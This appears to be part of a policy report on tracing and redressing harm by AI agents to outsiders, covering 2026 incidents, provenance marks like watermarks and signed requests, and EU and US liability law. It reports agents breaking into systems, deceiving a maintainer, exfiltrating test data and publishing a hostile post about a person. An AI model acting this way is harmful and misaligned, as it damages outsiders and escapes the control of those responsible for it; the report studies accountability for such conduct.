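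Demir could protect the project without knowing who was behind the accounts, but nothing he tested pointed to AISI, a British government laboratory. AISI found the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the test within about an hour and later contacted Demir and the maintainer, as well as GitHub, where the exchange took place, and others.

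AISI acknowledged that it had partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off some of the developers' safeguards. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. The removal protected other users, but anyone who wants to examine the exchange may now depend more on copies that AISI or GitHub kept. Shambaugh, by contrast, had asked GitHub to preserve his attacker's account as a public record.

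### Who supplied each piece of information

| Case | When the agent acted | Who noticed the act | Who recognised an AI | Who identified the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | Shortly before 12 February | Shambaugh, by 12 February | Shambaugh, before the attack | The operator, six days after the attack, without a name |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, on 20 July, partly from Hugging Face's evidence |
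| Organisations entered by Claude | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic, which contacted them on 27 July |
| AISI test | 25–28 July | Demir, by 28 July, and AISI, on 28 July | AISI, on 28 July | AISI, which had told GitHub and others by 4 August |

In all four cases, the responsible side was the first to publicly name the operator. Outsiders sometimes noticed the act and sometimes recognised that an AI was involved, and Hugging Face came closest to naming the operator first.

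A case usually becomes known as an AI agent case because somebody has established that an agent was involved. Other cases tend to look like ordinary hacking or online abuse, or leave no trace that the victim notices. If AISI had kept quiet, Demir would have remembered a quarrel with two dishonest programmers. The organisations that Claude entered would have had nothing to report. The known cases do not show how often operators stay silent, or that outsiders can never identify an operator.

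The organisations that came forward, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, were also unusual because they had detailed logs, security staff and public reputations, and were running tests rather than committing fraud. A criminal would have no reason to write to the victim. Some victims may also prefer to stay silent. An article published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance specialists, describes Shambaugh's loss of privacy from coming forward as tremendous.

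Test runs don't show how often AI agents act against outsiders in ordinary use. Anthropic found intrusions in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in twelve, but they ran different tests and counted different things. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures by AI laboratories within nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

Researchers could get a better estimate by sampling harmful actions that operators already know about from their logs and asking how many of the people affected had noticed them. Anthropic's review did this by accident and found that neither of the two affected parties had noticed, but two is far too few to generalise from.

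### Did anyone have a duty to tell them?

When OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI announced the incidents, they did not cite a legal duty to tell the people affected, and few existing laws could impose one.

Data breach laws mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data, and they do not require the intruder to inform the victim. Under the GDPR, a controller generally has to report a breach to the data protection authority, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. American states have similar rules for businesses that hold personal data. Hugging Face would therefore have had to notify its own users if the agents had reached their personal data, and it promised to contact affected parties "as required".

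They also work badly when the victim has noticed nothing. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude reached an organisation's database containing several hundred rows of live data. If those rows described people, the organisation may have had to notify them, but it could not do so until Anthropic told it about the breach. Arguably, a company whose agent copies personal data becomes a controller of the copy and must inform the people itself. The company would reply that it never decided to collect the data, and courts have not yet settled this.

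Laws written for AI require incidents to be reported to governments. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires reports of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both laws set high thresholds for reporting, and the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model's release. Neither law gives victims a right to be told, and a public incident database would help only victims who thought to search it.

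Negligence law comes a little closer to requiring a warning. American courts sometimes hold that a person who has created a continuing danger must take reasonable care to prevent further harm, which can include warning people. But these cases mostly concern physical injury, and would be hard to apply to stolen credentials or a hostile blog post.

### Proposals and objections

After the incidents, some of those involved called for better detection. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to review their own test records. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why any leading laboratory would not monitor its agents' logs constantly. Neither reviewing records nor monitoring logs would require a company to tell outsiders what it found.

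Lawmakers could create such an obligation by adapting data breach law so that the agent's operator, rather than the breached organization, has to give notice. Anyone who runs an agent and learns that it has entered a system or deceived a person without permission would have to tell those affected within a fixed time. The notice would cover what the agent did and when, which model it used, and whom to contact. If the operator could not be found, the duty could pass to the company hosting the model.

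A notification deadline alone would have changed little in 2026. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agent to the incident. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, and AISI told GitHub and others within a week. The long delay was in detection, since Anthropic did not find the April intrusion until July. A duty to notify that began only when a company became aware of the harm would reward companies for not looking, so it would need to come with a duty to monitor.

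Companies could object that every notice invites a lawsuit, and that the most careful companies would be hurt most. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic's review exposed incidents that two of the targets had missed. A regulator could reduce fines for companies that give prompt notice. Limiting the victim's own claim would make less sense, because the victim did not cause the problem.

The number of people to notify is another difficulty. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets before entering one. Letters to all 9,000 would mostly alarm people who had suffered no harm, and recipients might soon ignore them. Requiring notice only when an agent has entered a system, deceived someone or caused damage would keep the numbers manageable, but a company would then decide for itself whether it had to give notice, as operators already do with automated decisions.

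Early notices can also be wrong, or reveal a weakness before the victim has fixed it. These risks are a good reason to tell the victim privately before telling the public, but a weak one for not telling the victim at all, since the victim often has to make the repair.

Cases like Shambaugh's are the hardest, because a private person running an agent from home may not know that the duty exists and may not be watching the agent at all. Placing the duty on model companies would require them to inspect more of their customers' activity, which would reduce those customers' privacy, and each company might still see only part of what an agent did. Identifiers that tie an agent to its operator would make enforcement easier, but only if operators used them.

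### Compensation, lawsuits and reviews

Once Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's models were behind the breach, it could ask OpenAI for compensation. It also got help from OpenAI, which gave it access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but he later made a demand worth $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the report.

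On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case meritless. California also sued in November, and OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

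Hugging Face is not one of the two plaintiffs. An order against future hacking could protect other outsiders, but it would not compensate anyone for the July break-in. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee have also written to OpenAI for answers.

All three testing organisations turned to outside reviewers. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic opened talks with METR about a review with access to all the transcripts, and AISI said it intended to involve METR as well. Anthropic also said it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached among those Claude had entered.

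Shambaugh received what he called a half-hearted apology. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went quiet.

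## Can technical marks and records trace an action to an AI system and its operator?

Technical marks can sometimes show an outsider that AI made a text or an image, and signed web traffic can lead to the company that runs an AI agent. Neither usually reveals the operator, so somebody has to search the records of a company that knows its customers, such as the agent's host.

An outsider may need to find out whether AI was involved, which system it was, and who it acted for. Answering one question may not help with the others. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh identified itself as an AI, but he still could not find out who owned it.

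### Was it made by AI?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates from the wording of a text whether a language model wrote it. Anyone can use one without the model developer's help. Detectors miss some AI-written texts and wrongly flag some human-written ones.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when most of the texts it checks are human-written. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 texts are AI-written. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 human-written texts will flag 95 AI-written texts and 45 human-written ones, so about 32% of the flagged texts are human-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were AI-written, about 84% of the flagged texts would be human-written.

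Real error rates depend on the detector, the model and the writer, and a rate measured on older models may not hold for new ones. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its own detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, only about 24% of the flagged texts in the example would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool within months. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. Newer detectors may do much better, but anyone relying on one needs to know its error rate on writing similar to the text being checked.

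A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its output. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose a word from one of them. Someone with the key can later count the words from the favored halves. In unwatermarked text of *n* words, the count should be around *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 200 words that means about 100, give or take 7, so a count of 140 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one text in ten million. For 20 words, a count of 14 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two-line refusal email in the invented tenant's case would therefore be too short for a reliable test.

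Under C2PA, a standard for provenance data from a coalition of technology and media companies, the software that makes an image can attach a record of how it did so, along with a digital fingerprint of the image. The signer, often the software's maker, uses a private key to sign the record, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the image since, but the record itself may still be false.

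*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can strip out attached data and may be able to remove watermarks. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a human made something.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The grace period for older systems, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as short, has ended. The marks must be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

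In June the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts drew up the code (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). It sets out practical steps for complying with Article 50, which providers must do whether or not they follow the code.

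Article 50 requires a mark showing that content is artificial. The mark does not have to name the operator, and it does not show whether AI influenced a decision. If the landlord read the score of 38 and typed the refusal by hand, the email would contain no trace of AI. If the landlord had decided alone and used a chatbot to write the email, it might contain a watermark even though AI had no part in the decision.

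### Which system sent the request?

An AI agent that visits a website leaves an internet address and usually a line of text identifying the software. Anyone can copy that line, and cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is developing a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. The current draft is Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

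The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key, and publishes the public one at a web address it controls. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the web address, and the website receiving the requests fetches the public key to check the signature. The web address is the identifier, so no central body issues identifiers.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature may not show that AI was involved.

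The signature may also cover less than a harmed person needs. In its simplest form, it covers the name of the website and the address of the key, but not the page requested or the data sent. Someone who intercepts a signature could reuse it on the same website until it expires, which the draft recommends should take no more than 24 hours. A company facing a complaint could therefore argue that somebody else had reused its agent's signature. Agents can weaken this argument by signing more of each request.

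Suppose the price-monitoring agent that flooded the small shop had signed its requests, and the shop had kept the signatures. The owner could then look up the web address and check that the key matched. The draft *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that companies also publish a "card" describing their agent, with a name and contact details. The owner could send that contact the times and signatures of the requests, and the company could search its records for the customer responsible. However, the name and contact details are optional, and lists of these cards may be private. The draft's privacy section is unfinished and so far covers only the access logs of those lists.

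The company may also use the same key for many customers. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press, Amazon's agent service signs with one key for the whole service and plans to add customer-specific keys. Those keys would make complaints easier to trace, but they would also make it easier for websites to track each customer across the internet.

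Some large companies already use signed requests. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its traffic. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks signatures across its network. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on agent payment systems that use the same method. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses.

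Such marks were rarer a year ago. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found only one that signed its requests, ChatGPT Agent, and seven with published, stable identifiers. For 21 agents, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation suggests.

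Many agents may never send a signature. Loosemore (2026), a consultant, explains in *Know Your Agent* that some work inside the user's own browser or phone, so they may look like an ordinary logged-in customer to a website. Researchers are trying to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system for "fingerprinting" web agents. A correct match would help identify the product but might not show who was using it, since thousands of people may use the same one.

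### On whose behalf was it acting?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every running copy of an AI system its own ID. A copy is roughly one chat session. The company hosting the system would issue the ID, which would combine a code for the system with a code for the session. The ID could link to the system's documentation and past incidents, and to the IDs of any agents that created the copy or that the copy created. The ID would include the user's identity only where the stakes were high.

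In one example, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates several sub-agents to make the calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the phone company tells the police, who contact the hosting companies named in the IDs, with a warrant if necessary. The police then follow the links between IDs to find the original agent and its user.

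The victims don't have to decipher an ID themselves, but they depend on the police to take up the case. Chan and colleagues also concede that the police might reach the same user by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. Saving time could still matter a great deal if, as Chocron and colleagues worry, agents cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

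A delegation credential is evidence that a particular person authorised an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The company that manages the account checks the user's identity and signs a digital token about them. The user registers the agent with that company, and the agent gets a token describing it. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and for how long. A bank or shop can check all three tokens before it lets the agent act.

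The credential ties the agent to an account, which may be no more than an email address. The bank or shop that received the credential has a record of who authorised the agent, but an outsider would have to ask for it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also objects that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards. If GitHub had required such a credential, it might have known who owned the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but the credential would not have shown whether the owner approved the hostile post.

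A complaint can reach an operator whose identity is not public. Under a scheme that Chan and colleagues outlined in 2025, a trusted intermediary would hold the operator's identity and reveal or use it only when necessary, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. They leave open who would run this service for agents, who could ask for a name, and on what conditions. Those details would determine whether the scheme helped the shop, because a registry that accepted requests only from the police would be of little use to an owner who had lost one day's sales.

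| Mark or record | Who issues it | What it shows | Who could find the operator from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector result | Anyone who runs the detector | An estimate of whether AI wrote the text | Nobody |
| Watermark | The company running the AI system | That the system probably made the content | Usually nobody |
| C2PA record | Often the maker of the software | Who signed the record, and that the file is unchanged | Anyone, if the record names the operator |
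| Signed web request | The company running the agent | That someone with the company's key signed it | The company, if its logs identify the customer |
| Agent ID (proposed) | The company hosting the agent | Which session acted | The hosting company |
| Delegation credential (proposed) | The account company and the user | That an account holder authorised the agent | The account company and the service that received it |

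### Detailed logs without a way to complain

Public documents about AI agents fairly often describe records of what the agent did. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 such documents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, such as histories of the agent's actions. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action.

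These figures do not show how common such procedures are in practice. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and they could count only what was public. Research papers made up 46 of the 63 documents, and there is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper about a new coding agent. The count of one also excludes 28 documents that partly described a way to challenge an action. Even so, the gap between 37 and one is wide, and it is consistent with most logs being meant to help developers find faults.

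Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action a reference number that an affected person could quote. That person would see only the action that affected them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction. This would be better than handing over a full log, which might contain passwords or other people's private data. The number would still have to reach the person. A signed web request could carry it, because the IETF draft lets agents add and sign extra fields.

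### Privacy, private agents and forged identifiers

Records that help a harmed person could also compromise the privacy of everyone who uses an agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions would reveal much more than visits to several airline websites. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect a person's activities across parts of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers and put people's safety at risk.

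Web Bot Auth avoids some of this danger. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a specific person and prefer keys that represent a company or a role. This protects people who use agents for private matters, but it would also have protected Shambaugh's attacker. South and colleagues point to credentials that disclose only the facts a particular service needs, so a website might learn that a real person is behind an agent without learning who it is. A harmed person would still need someone who could reveal the name.

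It is harder to ensure that agents carry IDs and marks when people run them on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its files, and run it without attaching an ID. Article 50 applies to openly released systems too, but a private user can switch the marking off. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requirements for the services that agents need. For example, a phone company could refuse to connect an agent that has no ID. To avoid shutting out people who run their own agents, an automated service could issue them IDs, as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites.

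The proposal's main candidates for IDs are large payments and services for contacting people, rather than every setting. It would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate. Similar reasoning could apply to opening accounts, since an agent with many accounts can pose as many people.

Payments are probably the easiest place to start requiring agent IDs. Banks already have to check who their customers are, so an agent ID would add little to what they know about the person, but it would record that an agent acted and which one. Accounts are harder because the service first has to tell agents from people. If an agent can fill in the sign-up form as a human would, the service can enforce the rule only by checking everyone, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Neither requirement would help the shop whose website was flooded with requests, because loading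 a web page doesn't require an account or a payment.

The shop could refuse all unsigned traffic, but it would lose most of its human customers, whose browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. For more consequential acts, Loosemore recommends adding safeguards that work even when nobody can tell whether software is acting, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, receipts and a way to undo the action. These can reduce harm without identifying anyone.

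Forged identifiers could direct complaints at innocent people. Someone who steals an agent's key can make copies with "no cryptographic distinction" between them, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key at once. The company that owns the key can remove it from its website, but other websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies. People could also lend a genuine ID to others.

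A genuine ID can also mislead, for example if it includes a safety certificate from a careless inspector. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

For these reasons, Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that investigators should not rely on IDs alone. Innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. A valid signature would give the shop's owner good grounds to ask the company named in it to check its logs. But the owner would need those logs or other evidence before blaming one of the company's customers.

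## Which company in the chain answers to the injured person in law?

In both the European Union and the United States, which company must compensate a person harmed by an AI system depends mostly on the kind of harm. In Europe, liability usually falls on the operator under data protection law and on the company that made the system under product liability law. In the United States, a rejected job or rental applicant may be able to sue the system's vendor as well as the employer or landlord. Money lost because of a stranger's AI agent is often the hardest to recover, because several of these laws do not cover purely financial harm.

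| Company | Main routes in the EU | Main routes in the US | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | GDPR, discrimination law, national negligence law | Discrimination law, negligence | It could not have spotted the fault |
| Vendor | Product liability, GDPR | Discrimination law, credit-reporting law | The operator made the decision |
| Model developer | Product liability for a defective component, sometimes the GDPR | Negligence and product liability, both largely untested | The vendor built the model into a bad product |
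| Cloud host | GDPR, for its own failings | Negligence, rarely | It only supplied the servers |

### The operator

For decisions about people in Europe, the GDPR offers the most direct route. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or processor. The operator is usually a controller. If the person shows that a breach caused the damage, a controller involved in the processing is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

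The damage can be distress as well as lost money. Courts should interpret "damage" broadly, according to *Recital 146 UK GDPR*, a passage in the preamble reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. It also ruled that the person must prove she suffered some damage, because a breach alone is not enough.

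If several companies are responsible for the same damage, the same chapter of the GDPR makes each of them liable for all of it. Suppose a court puts a woman's loss at €3,000 and finds a landlord one-quarter responsible and a screening company three-quarters responsible. She can collect the full €3,000 from the landlord, who can then claim €2,250 from the screening company. If the screening company has gone bankrupt, the landlord, rather than the woman, bears that loss.

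Discrimination law also leads to the operator, because the employer or landlord is the one who turns the person down. Some American states have made it harder for operators to blame the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, extends beyond employment and prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault, so AB 316 does not settle which company pays.

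A German court rejected similar excuses in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued that users could check the answers themselves, and the court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling may not survive an appeal. The court also did not have to choose between companies, because Google trained the model, built the search product and published the summaries. A news site that published a false summary from another company's model would probably be liable as Google was, but the ruling does not show whether the model's developer would be liable too.

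Schneier also cites a 2024 decision against Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promises. The claimant in that case was a customer. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario as an outsider rather than a customer, over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender, and his case is still open.

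Operators of AI agents are harder to sue when the victim is a business that has only lost money. If an agent floods a small shop's website with requests, the owner cannot use the GDPR, because nobody misused the owner's personal data. Courts in the United States and several European countries also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss when the two sides had no prior relationship. The owner might have a stronger claim if the traffic interfered with the shop's servers or the operator broke a computer misuse law. Many computer misuse laws require intent, though, and someone who set up a price-monitoring agent badly probably intended no harm.

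### The vendor as a manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products that first reach the EU market, or first come into use there, after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

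The new directive expressly covers software. According to its preamble, reproduced in *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (EU Monitor, 2024), this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so a publisher is not liable under the directive for the contents of an e-book. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as information or as part of a product.

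A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French AI news site, applies this to companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand. These companies are liable for harm to people but not for lost money. An operator can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service.

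Suppose a delivery robot runs into a cyclist because its vision software fails to recognise her. She can claim compensation from the robot's manufacturer and, if the vision software was defective, from the company that made it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised EU representative. These companies are jointly liable, and no contract between them can reduce what they owe her. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The last condition gives more time to people who cannot find out who made a system, but the right to compensation generally expires after ten years.

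If the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask a distributor, such as the shop that sold the robot, to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

This deadline gives sellers a strong reason to answer, but a distributor can satisfy the request by naming its own supplier, so the injured person may have to work her way up the chain, a month at a time. The rule also binds only companies that supply a product to others, which excludes a restaurant that only uses the robot or a landlord who uses screening software. The operator is often the only company an outsider knows, and the directive does not require it to name anyone.

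The directive is also narrow in the harms it covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives two examples, a monitoring program that goes wrong and floods a building and a chatbot that induces a user to harm themselves. Only individuals can claim. The cyclist could recover the cost of her broken leg and her own bicycle, but not the cost of a bicycle she used only for deliveries.

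Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim, which excludes most of the harm from automated decisions. A person who wrongly loses a job, a loan or a flat has suffered a financial loss and perhaps discrimination. A refusal that caused diagnosed depression might be covered if a court accepted that bad scoring makes software unsafe. Most victims of the AI agents in the 2026 incidents would have no claim. Hugging Face would be excluded because it is a company, and Scott Shambaugh because the post about him damaged his reputation, which is not a type of harm covered.

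The new law is a directive, so it also depends on each member state passing its own legislation by 9 December 2026. Austria was late. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not yet put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company until it is part of national law. Until then, Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who lost out because of the delay might try to claim from the Austrian state.

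### Becoming a provider under the AI Act

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an operator or vendor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that started using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become a provider and take on duties over the system's design. The original provider would lose that role for the new system but would have to cooperate with the employer unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

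None of this entitles an injured person to damages. Public authorities enforce the AI Act, and companies pay any fines to the state. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on compensation but later withdrew it.

The Act can still help indirectly, because a court may presume under the Product Liability Directive that a system was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule. The Act's amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also leaves the GDPR intact, so a person can claim under Article 82 of the GDPR whether or not the system counts as high-risk.

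### The vendor in American courts

American discrimination law applies to employers and landlords, and vendors often argue that they are neither. The most closely watched test of this argument is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. *Algorithm as Agent*, a law review essay (Chang, 2026), reports that every company rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

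The federal employment discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. The court distinguished this from an employer using a spreadsheet program to filter out every applicant over forty, because the company that made the spreadsheet program takes no part in that decision.

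According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the judge asked both sides before ruling whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers might not know what the service did, and so would have no discriminatory intent. If the law did not cover the vendor either, applicants could not hold anyone responsible for deliberate discrimination.

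The agency theory has survived several rounds since then, but the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

| Date | Stage of *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The court dismisses the first complaint but lets Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | It accepts the agency theory for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without any need to prove intent. It dismisses the claims of intentional discrimination |
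| May 2025 | It provisionally lets applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide collective action on age |
| March 2026 | It rules that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| June 2026 | It lets claims under California law and a disability claim go ahead |
| July 2026 | It refuses Workday permission for an early appeal |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposes a class action and asks the court to break up the age collective |
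| 9 March 2027 | Hearing on both questions |

In the June ruling, the judge accepted that there was a sufficient link to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, reads this as a sign that applicants living elsewhere may be able to use California's discrimination law. HR Dive reports that the disability claim survived after the plaintiffs tied a cancer survivor's rejections to screening for medical leave and patterns of treatment.

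Even if the agency theory holds, it covers only what Workday's own AI does. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that the age-discrimination collective excludes anyone screened purely on criteria the employer chose. An applicant can rarely tell from a rejection which kind of screening took place.

Workday is using this uncertainty in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the November filings, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the plaintiffs are suing over rejections,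 so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software made a difference.

The theory also has a legal weakness, because an agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, and an employer cannot see or direct how Workday's software ranks people. Chang argues that control includes the right to intervene, which an employer has even if it never switches off a feature, overrides a recommendation or ends the contract. In October 2025 California adopted a rule under which an "agent" includes anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

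The agreement between this rule, the judge's orders and the plaintiffs' complaint is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang suggests, because the plaintiffs wrote their complaint to win the case and California finished its rule after the judge's 2024 order. No appeals court has ruled on the theory in this case. Workday could also win the age claim on other grounds. It points to two federal appeals courts that have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026).

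The SafeRent settlement left the same dispute open in housing. Mary Louis and other applicants had argued that SafeRent's score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic people, partly because it relied on credit history and gave no weight to housing vouchers, which guarantee much of the rent. The judge let their Fair Housing Act claims continue, but a settlement sets no precedent, so another screening company could again argue that the landlords decide whom to accept as tenants.

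A claim under credit-reporting law does not depend on who made the decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that compiles reports about people must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible, and people can sue it directly if it does not. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another recruitment company, under this Act and a similar Californian law. HR Dive reports that Eightfold allegedly gathered information about applicants without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". Chang suggests that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations to human recruiters, so it is harder to present as the employers' agent. The applicants will have to persuade the court that an AI ranking counts as a consumer report.

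### The model developer and the cloud host

A model developer can be liable in Europe as the maker of a component. If a defective model makes a vendor's product defective, the injured person can claim from both companies. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions. Manufacturers normally also have a defence for defects that arose after they sold the product, but not for defects caused by software updates they control. This exception matters for models that a developer keeps changing after vendors have built on them.

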